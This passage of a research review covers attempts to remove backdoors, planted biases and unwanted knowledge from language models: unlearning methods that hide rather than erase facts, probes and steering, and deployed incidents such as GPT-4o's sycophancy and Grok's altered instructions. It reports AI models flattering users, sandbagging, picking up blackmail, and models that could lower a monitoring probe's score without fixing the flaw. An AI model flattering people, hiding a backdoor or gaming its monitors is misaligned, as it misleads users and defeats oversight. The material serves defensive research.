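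Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples.

| Starting point | Attack success after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter repaired with an existing method | 92–100% | 100% |
| Adapter repaired with their own final method | 0–1% | 25–43% |

Li and Kim's adapter method, LoRA-Patch and several older pruning methods all belong in the middle row. Fu and Gao's result after one pass shows that the repaired adapters had kept something that a clean model lacks. Their results after two passes reveal nothing about the existing repairs, because two passes over five examples are enough to plant the backdoor in a clean model.

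This happens because the repair changes *B* but not *A*. Suppose *A* turns the trigger into the number 1, and *B* turns that number into a push of strength 3 towards the bad answer. The repair sets the 3 to zero, but *A* still turns the trigger into 1. During training, *B* changes in proportion to the number it receives from *A*. In a fresh adapter, where *A* is random, the trigger might produce only 0.1. One training step would then change *B* a tenth as much, and because the output multiplies *B* by the same 0.1, the push towards the bad answer would grow a hundredth as fast.

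Fu and Gao's final method removes six directions instead of one, from both *A* and *B*, and fills the freed channels with directions from an adapter trained on harmless data. Removal alone could at best make the adapter behave like the clean base model, which learns the backdoor in two passes. The figure after two passes is better because the harmless directions make the bad examples harder to learn. An adapter trained only on harmless data was similarly resistant, at 42 per cent. Some of these percentages are based on only twelve test prompts, and the final method was tested on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The exact values therefore matter less than the pattern.

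A company that trusts the base model has the simpler option of deleting the adapter. A backdoor that came with the adapter lies entirely inside it, so deletion is certain to remove the backdoor, along with whatever useful skill the company downloaded the adapter for. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried adding a correction to the activations of 16 backdoored models each time the models ran. This method leaves the backdoor in the weights.

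### How unlearning works

Researchers developed unlearning mainly to remove knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems or make biological weapons. Its methods and failures are better documented than those of backdoor removal. The developer needs a forget set of texts about the unwanted subject and a retain set of texts the model should still handle well.

Gradient ascent reverses normal training. Training usually lowers the loss on a text by making its words more probable, and gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, the loss is 0.1. Pushing the probability down to 1 per cent raises the loss to 4.6, and pushing it to 0.01 per cent raises it to 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so the process would wreck the model if nothing held it back. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

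*L* = −*L*(forget) + *α* *L*(retain)

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the activations at a chosen layer. When the model reads a text from the forget set, RMU pushes the activations *h* towards a fixed random direction *r*, scaled by a constant *c*. When the model reads a text from the retain set, it keeps them close to the activations *h*₀ of the original model:

*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *c r*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

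Later layers then receive noise whenever the subject comes up. A third approach does not change the weights. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for the unwanted subject and sets them to a negative value when they activate.

Researchers test most of these methods on WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A score near 25 per cent is what guessing would achieve, but it does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce the answer, and RMU disrupts its processing of the subject, but neither has a step that specifically erases facts.

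### Bringing back facts by retraining on other facts

When an auditor wants to know whether knowledge was removed from a model, an ordinary relearning test is weak evidence, because a model retrained on the removed facts may simply learn them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by using facts that have little to do with one another. They unlearned the whole set, retrained the model on four fifths of it, and tested the model on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't tell anybody when an unrelated one did, so any improvement on the untaught facts has to come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

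They base the test on an exact definition. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning procedure, then *U* has removed the fact only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, if the organisation had been founded in the other year. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but an attack that recovers the answer proves that the information is there.

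Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, this ratio was at least 88 per cent when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. If the original model scored 80 per cent, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 70 per cent. A model that had lost the facts completely and guessed among four options would score about 25 per cent, giving a ratio of about 31 per cent.

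Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Knowledge learned this way seemed easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They warn that evaluations using fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. The same warning could apply to model organisms, since researchers plant most of their flaws by fine-tuning. A method that durably removes those flaws might fail on one that the Alder assistant picked up in pretraining.

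Forgotten information can sometimes be recovered without retraining the model. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study with the University of Massachusetts in which models that appeared to have forgotten specific information revealed it when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). These models failed the unseen-case test. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used steering instead. Using only English texts, the researchers subtracted the unlearned model's activations from the original model's, then added the difference back to the unlearned model. This recovered some of the forgotten facts in English and in other languages, particularly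 Chinese. The unlearning had apparently added a fairly general "don't answer" signal that did not depend on the question's language.

### What unlearning changes inside a model

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows programme, studied what unlearning does to a model. A neuron in a language model computes a single number from the text so far and adds that number times a fixed vector to the activations. Shone and Dunlap interpret each neuron by what makes it fire and by which words its vector makes more likely. They compared published models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's computer-security questions with the same models before unlearning, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

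A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that some unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent on the usual test, which asks a model to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

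The methods hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. Gradient ascent and three related methods (NPO, SimNPO and TAR) blocked the answer near the output. The model seemed to compute it in its middle layers and suppress it in the last few. These methods amplified neurons that are active on all text to between 3 and 50 times their normal strength, or several hundred times for TAR. With the other group of methods, text about computer security triggered a disruption in the model's calculations. This group included the methods that looked most successful on the usual test.

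Shone and Dunlap call this mechanism "backdoor"-like. The developer has in effect added a hidden condition under which the model performs badly, much as the red team did with the password-locked models in the sandbagging game. An auditor who found the condition and didn't know about the unlearning could reasonably suspect sabotage.

The hiding was often easy to undo. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some suppressed answers to first place. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. Models that ranked the correct answer first on fewer than half the questions might well have been counted among the nine that seemed to have forgotten, so 14 may be an underestimate.

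Shone and Dunlap found that the same neurons also detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also helped in a blind audit of 68 adapters, ten of them clean. According to 凤凰网, the auditing agent, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the hidden behaviour in 40 per cent of runs when it could read only the model's outputs. This rose to 61 per cent when it could also exaggerate the change made by fine-tuning, and to 75 per cent when it could read the neurons as well. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the agent with the neuron readings identified it in all three attempts.

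### Removal that lasts

The most reliable way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model can still use information about biological threats if somebody includes it in the prompt.

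Filtering takes little compute compared with training, but it has to be done before pretraining. Applying it to an existing model means repeating pretraining, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical as a routine remedy.

Distillation can achieve something similar with less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) first ran an idealised test, training a model that had seen the unwanted material to imitate one that had not. The two then behaved alike, but a few steps of retraining restored the imitator's old ability. Cedar, the sandbagging model that had learned to imitate a smaller one, recovered in the same way. When Lee and colleagues instead trained a new, randomly initialised model on an unlearned model's answers, it learned the behaviour without the hidden ability. The new model did not inherit the weights that stored the knowledge, and the old model's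 answers did not contain it.

They also developed a version that needs less computing, which adds noise to the weights of the unlearned model instead of starting from random ones. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing, and only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data needed labels. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Even at 60 per cent of the computing used for pretraining, the method needs far more than CROW, which took four minutes.

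A developer who plans ahead can avoid the second training run. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which directs what a model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate module during training. In a model trained on web text, code and scientific papers, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, both at removing the ability and at preventing the model from relearning it from a small amount of malicious data, and did not harm general performance. With a related method from the Anthropic Fellows programme, an attacker needed seven times as much retraining to restore the removed abilities as after ordinary unlearning. Both methods require the developer to know, before training starts, which subjects it may later want to remove. The developer of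 the Alder assistant could not have set aside a module for a bias it did not yet know about.

### Removing a fact and removing a disposition

Almost all the evidence on durable removal concerns knowledge, whereas the Alder assistant's flaw is a disposition. The assistant needs knowledge of insecure login checks to avoid writing them, and it may have legitimate uses for knowledge of Alder's competitors. Filtering out either would make it a worse assistant. The repair has to break the connection between the two without removing either.

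That connection may be much easier to restore than a fact. In Fu and Gao's experiment, even a clean model acquired the backdoor from five examples. Retraining on other events, however extensive, could not teach a model the year of an event it had never read about. A filtered model can therefore stay ignorant under heavy retraining, but no repair can make the Alder assistant unable to learn favouritism again. At most, a developer can aim for a repaired assistant that learns it no faster than a clean one, or that has some added resistance, like the adapters with harmless directions.

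Distillation also affects the two differently. A student model does not learn a fact that never appears in its teacher's answers, and it probably does not learn a backdoor that depends on a password, because the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts give no sign of the backdoor. Broad traits can pass through answers that seem unrelated to them, as Conmy found when a student picked up its teacher's readiness to blackmail. A loyalty to Alder might therefore survive distillation into a new model if it affected all the assistant's work, but a narrow one might not.

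Editing particular neurons looks difficult in either case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of 18 facts, it took between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that link *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to García Márquez, the model instead named Borges, another famous Latin American author. Neurons also contribute to several facts. One pushes the model towards the word "John" whether the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove hacking knowledge could therefore damage an answer about the Bible. The companion study found that fine-tuning reuses neurons whose roles were already fixed in pretraining, so the neurons behind a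 planted bias may also have legitimate functions.

Deeb and Roger's test could be adapted to dispositions. The auditor would retrain the repaired Alder assistant on flawed login code for one competitor, then check the payment code it writes for another. The clean control matters even more here than for facts, because the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training on insecure code can make any model misbehave more widely. Suppose a clean assistant, after retraining on twenty examples, put security holes in 5 per cent of the second competitor's payment code, and the repaired assistant did so in 15 per cent. The extra 10 points would be evidence that the old favouritism was still in the weights after the repair, even if the repaired assistant had passed every test before the retraining.

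## Experiments that turn a finding into a repair

A good probe for misbehaviour gives an auditor a direction in the model's activations, which is all that steering needs. Researchers have tried to use the same vector both to detect the misbehaviour and to stop it, working with probes, features from sparse autoencoders and individual parts of a network.

### Steering along a detector's direction

In the *Ghost Hunt* study of November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried the idea on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the direction responsible for refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face have the word in their names. Most come from individual uploaders, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Because abliteration itself changes the weights,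 a user can't tell just by finding differences from the original model whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

The researchers built their steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post on probes for sleeper agents. Pushing the activations along this direction switched off backdoors no better than pushing them in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspect model would not normally know the trigger.

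Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A developer who checks for side effects only with such benchmarks could therefore conclude that harmful steering is harmless.

Abliteration removes a direction that helps to produce refusals, and the resulting model agrees to almost any request, so removing a direction can work very well. The direction from the six questions may not have tracked the backdoors in these models, or it may have tracked them without helping to produce them.

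### A direction that predicts behaviour without causing it

Suppose the Alder assistant's activations at some layer consist of two numbers, *L* and *S*. Later layers use only *S*, and the assistant weakens the login check whenever *S* is above 0.5. Both numbers are 0 in an ordinary project, but when a project imports the billing library, *L* is 4 and *S* is 1.

A probe that reads only *L* separates the two kinds of project perfectly. The table shows what happens when the auditor subtracts different directions.

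| Situation | Activations (*L*, *S*) | Probe score | Login check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary project | (0, 0) | 0 | Sound |
| Project with the library | (4, 1) | 4 | Weak |
| With the library, probe's direction subtracted | (0, 1) | 0 | Weak |
| With the library, *S* subtracted | (4, 0) | 4 | Sound |
| With the library, trigger's direction subtracted | (0, 0) | 0 | Sound |

Subtracting the probe's direction stops the probe from flagging the code, but the flaw remains. An auditor who checked this repair with the same probe would wrongly conclude that it had worked. Subtracting *S* fixes the code, but the probe still flags it.

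The trigger's direction, (4, 1), is the average difference between projects with the library and projects without it. Subtracting it works because it includes *S*. This may be why the trigger's direction did better in *Ghost Hunt*. In a real model, the difference would also include everything else the trigger changes, so subtracting it could disturb more than the backdoor.

The layer matters too. If the model computes *S* from *L*, subtracting *L* at an earlier layer, before that computation, would prevent the flaw.

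Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found that probes could predict the answers of models from four families even though the directions they read had little causal effect on those answers. When Ghosh asked the models to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, they called 41 to 89 per cent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent normally. A truth probe's readings shifted in the same direction, but removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect by at most 13 per cent. Another probe, at the position where the model gives its answer, had readings that correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

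### Detection and steering scored separately

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how often good detectors of a concept are also good at steering a model towards it. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. Most methods learned a direction for each concept from 144 examples. The researchers then tested whether the direction could recognise the concept in new texts, and whether adding it to the model's activations made the model write about the concept.

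An AI judge gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
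| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The three best detectors did not differ significantly in detection, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. The two rows for sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison, in which choosing the feature that best recognised the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly.

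A single direction can work fairly well for both detection and steering if trained for both. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to do this, and it came closest to fine-tuning and prompting. By contrast, the neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied matched trained methods at steering but usually not at detection.

AxBench tests whether steering can add a concept to an answer, whereas a repair has to remove a behaviour. Its scores also include the side effects of steering. For every method, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

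### Locating a fact and editing it

An auditor might do better by finding the part of the network that stores a behaviour. An early test of this approach used facts, because researchers already had methods for locating and editing them.

Causal tracing locates a fact in a model by damaging the input and then restoring some of the model's original activations. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the undamaged activations back into a few layers. If the probability rises to 0.462, the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability that those layers restore, is 0.5.

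In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J in this way. They then used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If editing worked best where the fact was stored, the edit should have succeeded more often in layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

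However, ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. These high scores also mean that a developer can overwrite a fact without knowing where it is stored, probably because an edit can supply a new answer without removing the old one.

Hase and colleagues then tried four variants of the editing task, including one that aimed to erase the fact. Tracing predicted success best when the edit had to recover the correct answer from a noisy input, which is nearly what tracing measures. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from tracing results.

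### Backdoor heads and a backdoor vector

Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attribution*, used a similar approach to disable backdoors. They planted three kinds in versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. One made the model refuse every request that began with "Current year: 2024", another made it answer harmful requests, and the third made it mislabel world news as sport.

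The researchers first used probes to detect triggered inputs, with an accuracy of more than 95 per cent. To find what carried the signal, they looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They averaged each head's output over triggered inputs and inserted that average while the model processed an ordinary input. They classed a head as a backdoor head if this made the planted response much more likely.

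Switching off about 3 per cent of the attention heads reduced attack success by around 90 per cent in the best cases. Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the backdoor heads to make a "backdoor vector". Subtracting it at a single point lowered attack success to as little as 0.39 per cent, and adding it triggered the backdoor on almost all ordinary inputs.

In 2026 another researcher repeated the experiment with the refusal backdoor and concluded that the attack success rate had greatly overstated how well the repair worked. The rate counted only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that". With 32 heads switched off, the Llama model used this sentence on 65 per cent of triggered requests, down from nearly all. But it refused most of the others with variants such as "We are sorry", so it still refused about 99 per cent of triggered requests.

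The backdoor vector did better, but much less well than it first seemed. The repaired Llama model gave good answers to 30.5 per cent of triggered requests, compared with 65.6 per cent without the trigger. The vector had therefore restored 46 per cent of normal performance, whereas the attack success rate implied 95 per cent. For Qwen, the figures were 28 and 75 per cent.

The attack success rate was also a poor guide to which layer to use. In the Llama model, the rate was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5 per cent of the answers were then a slightly shorter apology. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. Switching off heads also damaged answers to ordinary requests. In Qwen, this damage began with only two heads switched off, before the backdoor had weakened noticeably.

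### Removing the trigger's direction from the weights

It is easier to check whether normal behaviour has returned in an image classifier, because each image has a correct label. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) made this check on 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90 per cent of the time. They ran pairs of images, one with the trigger and one without, and took the average difference in activations as the trigger's direction *r*. They then removed *r* from every weight matrix that adds to the model's running activations, using the same operation that Fu and Gao used on adapters, so that no layer could add anything along *r*. If *r* pointed along *S* in the Alder example, *S* would stay at 0 for every project.

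| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images that get the attacker's label | 97.7% | 6.7% |
| Triggered images that get their correct label | 2.1% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary images that get their correct label | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The trigger also distorts the image, so the gap between 64.7 and 82.0 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that part of the backdoor survived. The one attack that mostly resisted the repair used a dataset with 100 classes and blended a faint pattern into the whole image.

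Steering with the same direction was less effective. Subtracting it at one layer, over the whole image, restored the correct label for 53.8 per cent of triggered images. The researchers did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, so steering might do better with those changes.

Karayalçin and colleagues do not present the method as a defence, because it requires the trigger. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues learned a mapping between the activations of two related language models with the same backdoor, and used it to transfer steering vectors from one to the other. The transferred vectors made about 80 per cent of the backdoored responses safe. A defender would still need a known way to suppress the backdoor in one of the models.

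### Features shared by several backdoors

Different backdoors may have enough in common that a defender can learn from known ones how to suppress an unknown one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and recorded which features differed most between the two. Five features were among the ten with the largest differences for at least two of three known backdoors. They then steered with these five features on four other backdoors.

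For comparison, they tried a direction built from another backdoor's trigger, and a general probe modelled on Anthropic's, built from 50 yes-or-no questions about good and bad behaviour. The table shows how much each reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B. The column headings identify two of the shared features by number.

| Unseen backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Another trigger's direction | General probe |
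|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 77% | 4% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 39% | 38% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by weight editing | 5% | 42% | 2% | 1% |

The general probe did poorly on three of the four backdoors, much as in *Ghost Hunt*. Some of the shared features did far better, although nobody had used the target's trigger to find them. But no single feature worked on all four, and a defender who can't set off the backdoor cannot tell which feature suppresses it.

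Adding the general probe's direction to ordinary prompts produced the planted behaviour in 99 to 100 per cent of cases for three of these backdoors, and in 46 per cent for the refusal backdoor. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose the Alder assistant weakens the login check when either *S* or another signal, *T*, is above 0.5. Raising *T* would cause weak checks in every project, but removing *T* would not help in projects with the billing library, where *S* is high. The sentiment figure may also be easy to reach, because there are only two labels and many kinds of strong intervention could produce the attacker's label.

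Suppressing the features also helped to prevent new backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed all five while they trained Qwen3-8B on poisoned data. This cut attack success from 95 to 3 per cent for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, and from 89 to 2 per cent for the backdoor that gives unsafe advice. In a small Gemma model, attack success for the unsafe-advice backdoor fell only from 32 to 29 per cent.

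The features worked less well for detection than for repair. The best single feature in each model separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.87.

### Misaligned personas

Emergent misalignment affects answers on many subjects, so researchers can study it without finding a trigger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning the model on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

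They looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and recorded the change in each of 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features.
2. They kept 1,000 features that had increased strongly.
3. They steered the original model with each one, and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of its answers incoherent.
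4. They interpreted these features by reading the texts that activated them most.

One of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The average increase in the feature's activation also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes predicted misalignment before tests of the model's answers revealed any. When the researchers trained a reasoning model to give bad answers, its reasoning sometimes described it as having a "bad boy" persona, which supports their interpretation of the feature as a persona.

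This is the clearest case of one finding serving all three stages, but the lasting repair didn't use the feature. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, fine-tuning it on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Good examples on a different subject from the bad ones also worked. A developer who knew the model was misaligned could have made the same repair without the feature. It is also unclear whether the repair was complete. *Conditional misalignment* warns that a repair like this can leave some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

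Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. To find the features' origins, the researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. A developer could filter out such stories before training, but they are common in ordinary fiction.

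### Steering during training, and probes as rewards

Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are an easier way to obtain a direction for a trait. The researcher describes the trait in words. A model then answers questions, first with instructions to show the trait and then with instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. The tests covered malice, flattery and making things up, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. How far fine-tuning moved a model along the vector correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

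Subtracting the vector from a fine-tuned model reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. When the researchers instead added the vector during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterwards, the model showed much less of the trait and lost little general knowledge. This method resembles inoculation prompting, with the vector in place of the instruction. It can prevent a flaw that the developer expects the data to teach, but it can't repair a finished model.

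A probe can also guide a repair without steering the model. In 2026 Goodfire, the company behind the probes for reward hacking, used other probes to provide rewards while training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with reinforcement learning. The probes estimated which of the model's factual claims it had made up, and training rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing them. The trained model made up 58 per cent fewer claims when the probes also ran alongside it, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

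For this to work, the probe only has to recognise bad answers reliably. Its direction doesn't have to cause the behaviour, because training finds the necessary changes to the weights. However, the model could learn to lower the probe's score without improving its answers. In the Alder example, training that penalised the probe's score could lower *L* and leave *S* as it was. Goodfire reduced this risk by applying the probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new answers, so the model in training could not improve its score by changing its own activations.

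This method also depends on how often the flaw appears during training. A model makes up facts in many ordinary conversations, so the probe can penalise this often. The Alder assistant's planted flaw would appear only if the training tasks included projects that use the billing library.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Three differences could explain why some of these findings led to a repair and others didn't: whether the direction caused the behaviour, whether the researchers knew the trigger, and whether the flaw was general or conditional. In the persona experiments, the flaw was general, so there was no trigger to find, and the researchers chose features for their effect on behaviour. When *Ghost Hunt* used the probe's direction, the flaw was conditional, so there was a trigger to find, and the direction hadn't been chosen for its effect on behaviour. Because the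 two results differ in all three ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

The conditional nature of the flaw can't be the whole explanation, because in *Ghost Hunt* the directions from the probe and from the trigger had different effects on the same backdoored models. The image classifiers also had conditional flaws, and removing one direction from their weights nearly eliminated most of them. Conversely, AxBench and Ghosh's experiment involved no hidden condition, yet good detectors still had little influence on what the models wrote.

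Knowing the trigger was neither necessary nor sufficient for repairing a model. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed some backdoors with features they had found in other backdoors. The backdoor vector, built from triggered inputs, restored less than half of normal performance.

The data therefore best support the explanation that a direction has to cause the behaviour. This explanation is partly circular, because a direction counts as causal when changing it changes the behaviour. It is useful only if a test on some inputs or models predicts the effect on others. The toxic persona feature passed such a test, since it worked in models fine-tuned on several kinds of bad advice, but the features that Mahmoud and colleagues found passed only for some backdoors.

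A direction's effect can also depend heavily on the strength at which it is added. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together. An auditor therefore has to test the exact intervention that the repair will use, at the same layer and strength.

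The trigger still matters in practice, because the behaviour has to appear before anyone can test what causes it. A model with emergent misalignment gives bad answers to ordinary questions, so OpenAI's researchers could quickly see whether steering had helped. The Alder assistant would be much harder to test, even if the auditor knew to use competitors' projects. Checking whether one direction removes the flaw takes as many tasks per group as detecting it did, about 1,900. Testing 1,000 candidates, as Wang and colleagues did, would take about 1.9 million tasks, and about 25 useless directions would appear to work by chance. Counting a probe's alarms instead of security holes would need fewer tasks, but subtracting a direction can stop the alarms without removing the holes from the code.

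## Records of misbehaviour in deployed systems

A developer can often stop a model from doing harm without repairing it, for example by restoring the previous version, deleting a line from the model's instructions or cutting off its internet access. These measures contain the harm but may leave the model's tendency to misbehave, which a repair has to remove. In several cases since April 2025, developers contained the harm well before they could show that they had repaired the model. Some of these cases involved publicly released models, and others happened during tests in which a model could reach real computer systems, by accident or by design.

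### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users noticed within days, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

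OpenAI took longer to explain the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mostly promised better training and instructions, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" before welcoming OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May. In that account, OpenAI said it believed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

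OpenAI could withdraw the update without first explaining why the model flattered users. Flattery might benefit the company by keeping users coming back, but training on user ratings could also produce it without anyone planning it. The rollback was certain to remove whatever the update had added, because the older weights had never been through that training. It could not ensure that a later model trained on similar ratings would be any better.

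### Grok's instructions and Elon Musk's views

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to it before each conversation, at about 3:15 on the morning of 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI reversed the change and promised further checks.

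Somebody clearly intended the effect in this case, because a person had to write the instruction, but it remained unclear who wrote it and why. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, so whoever wrote the instruction might have wanted to please him or to embarrass the company. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (The Decoder, 2025).

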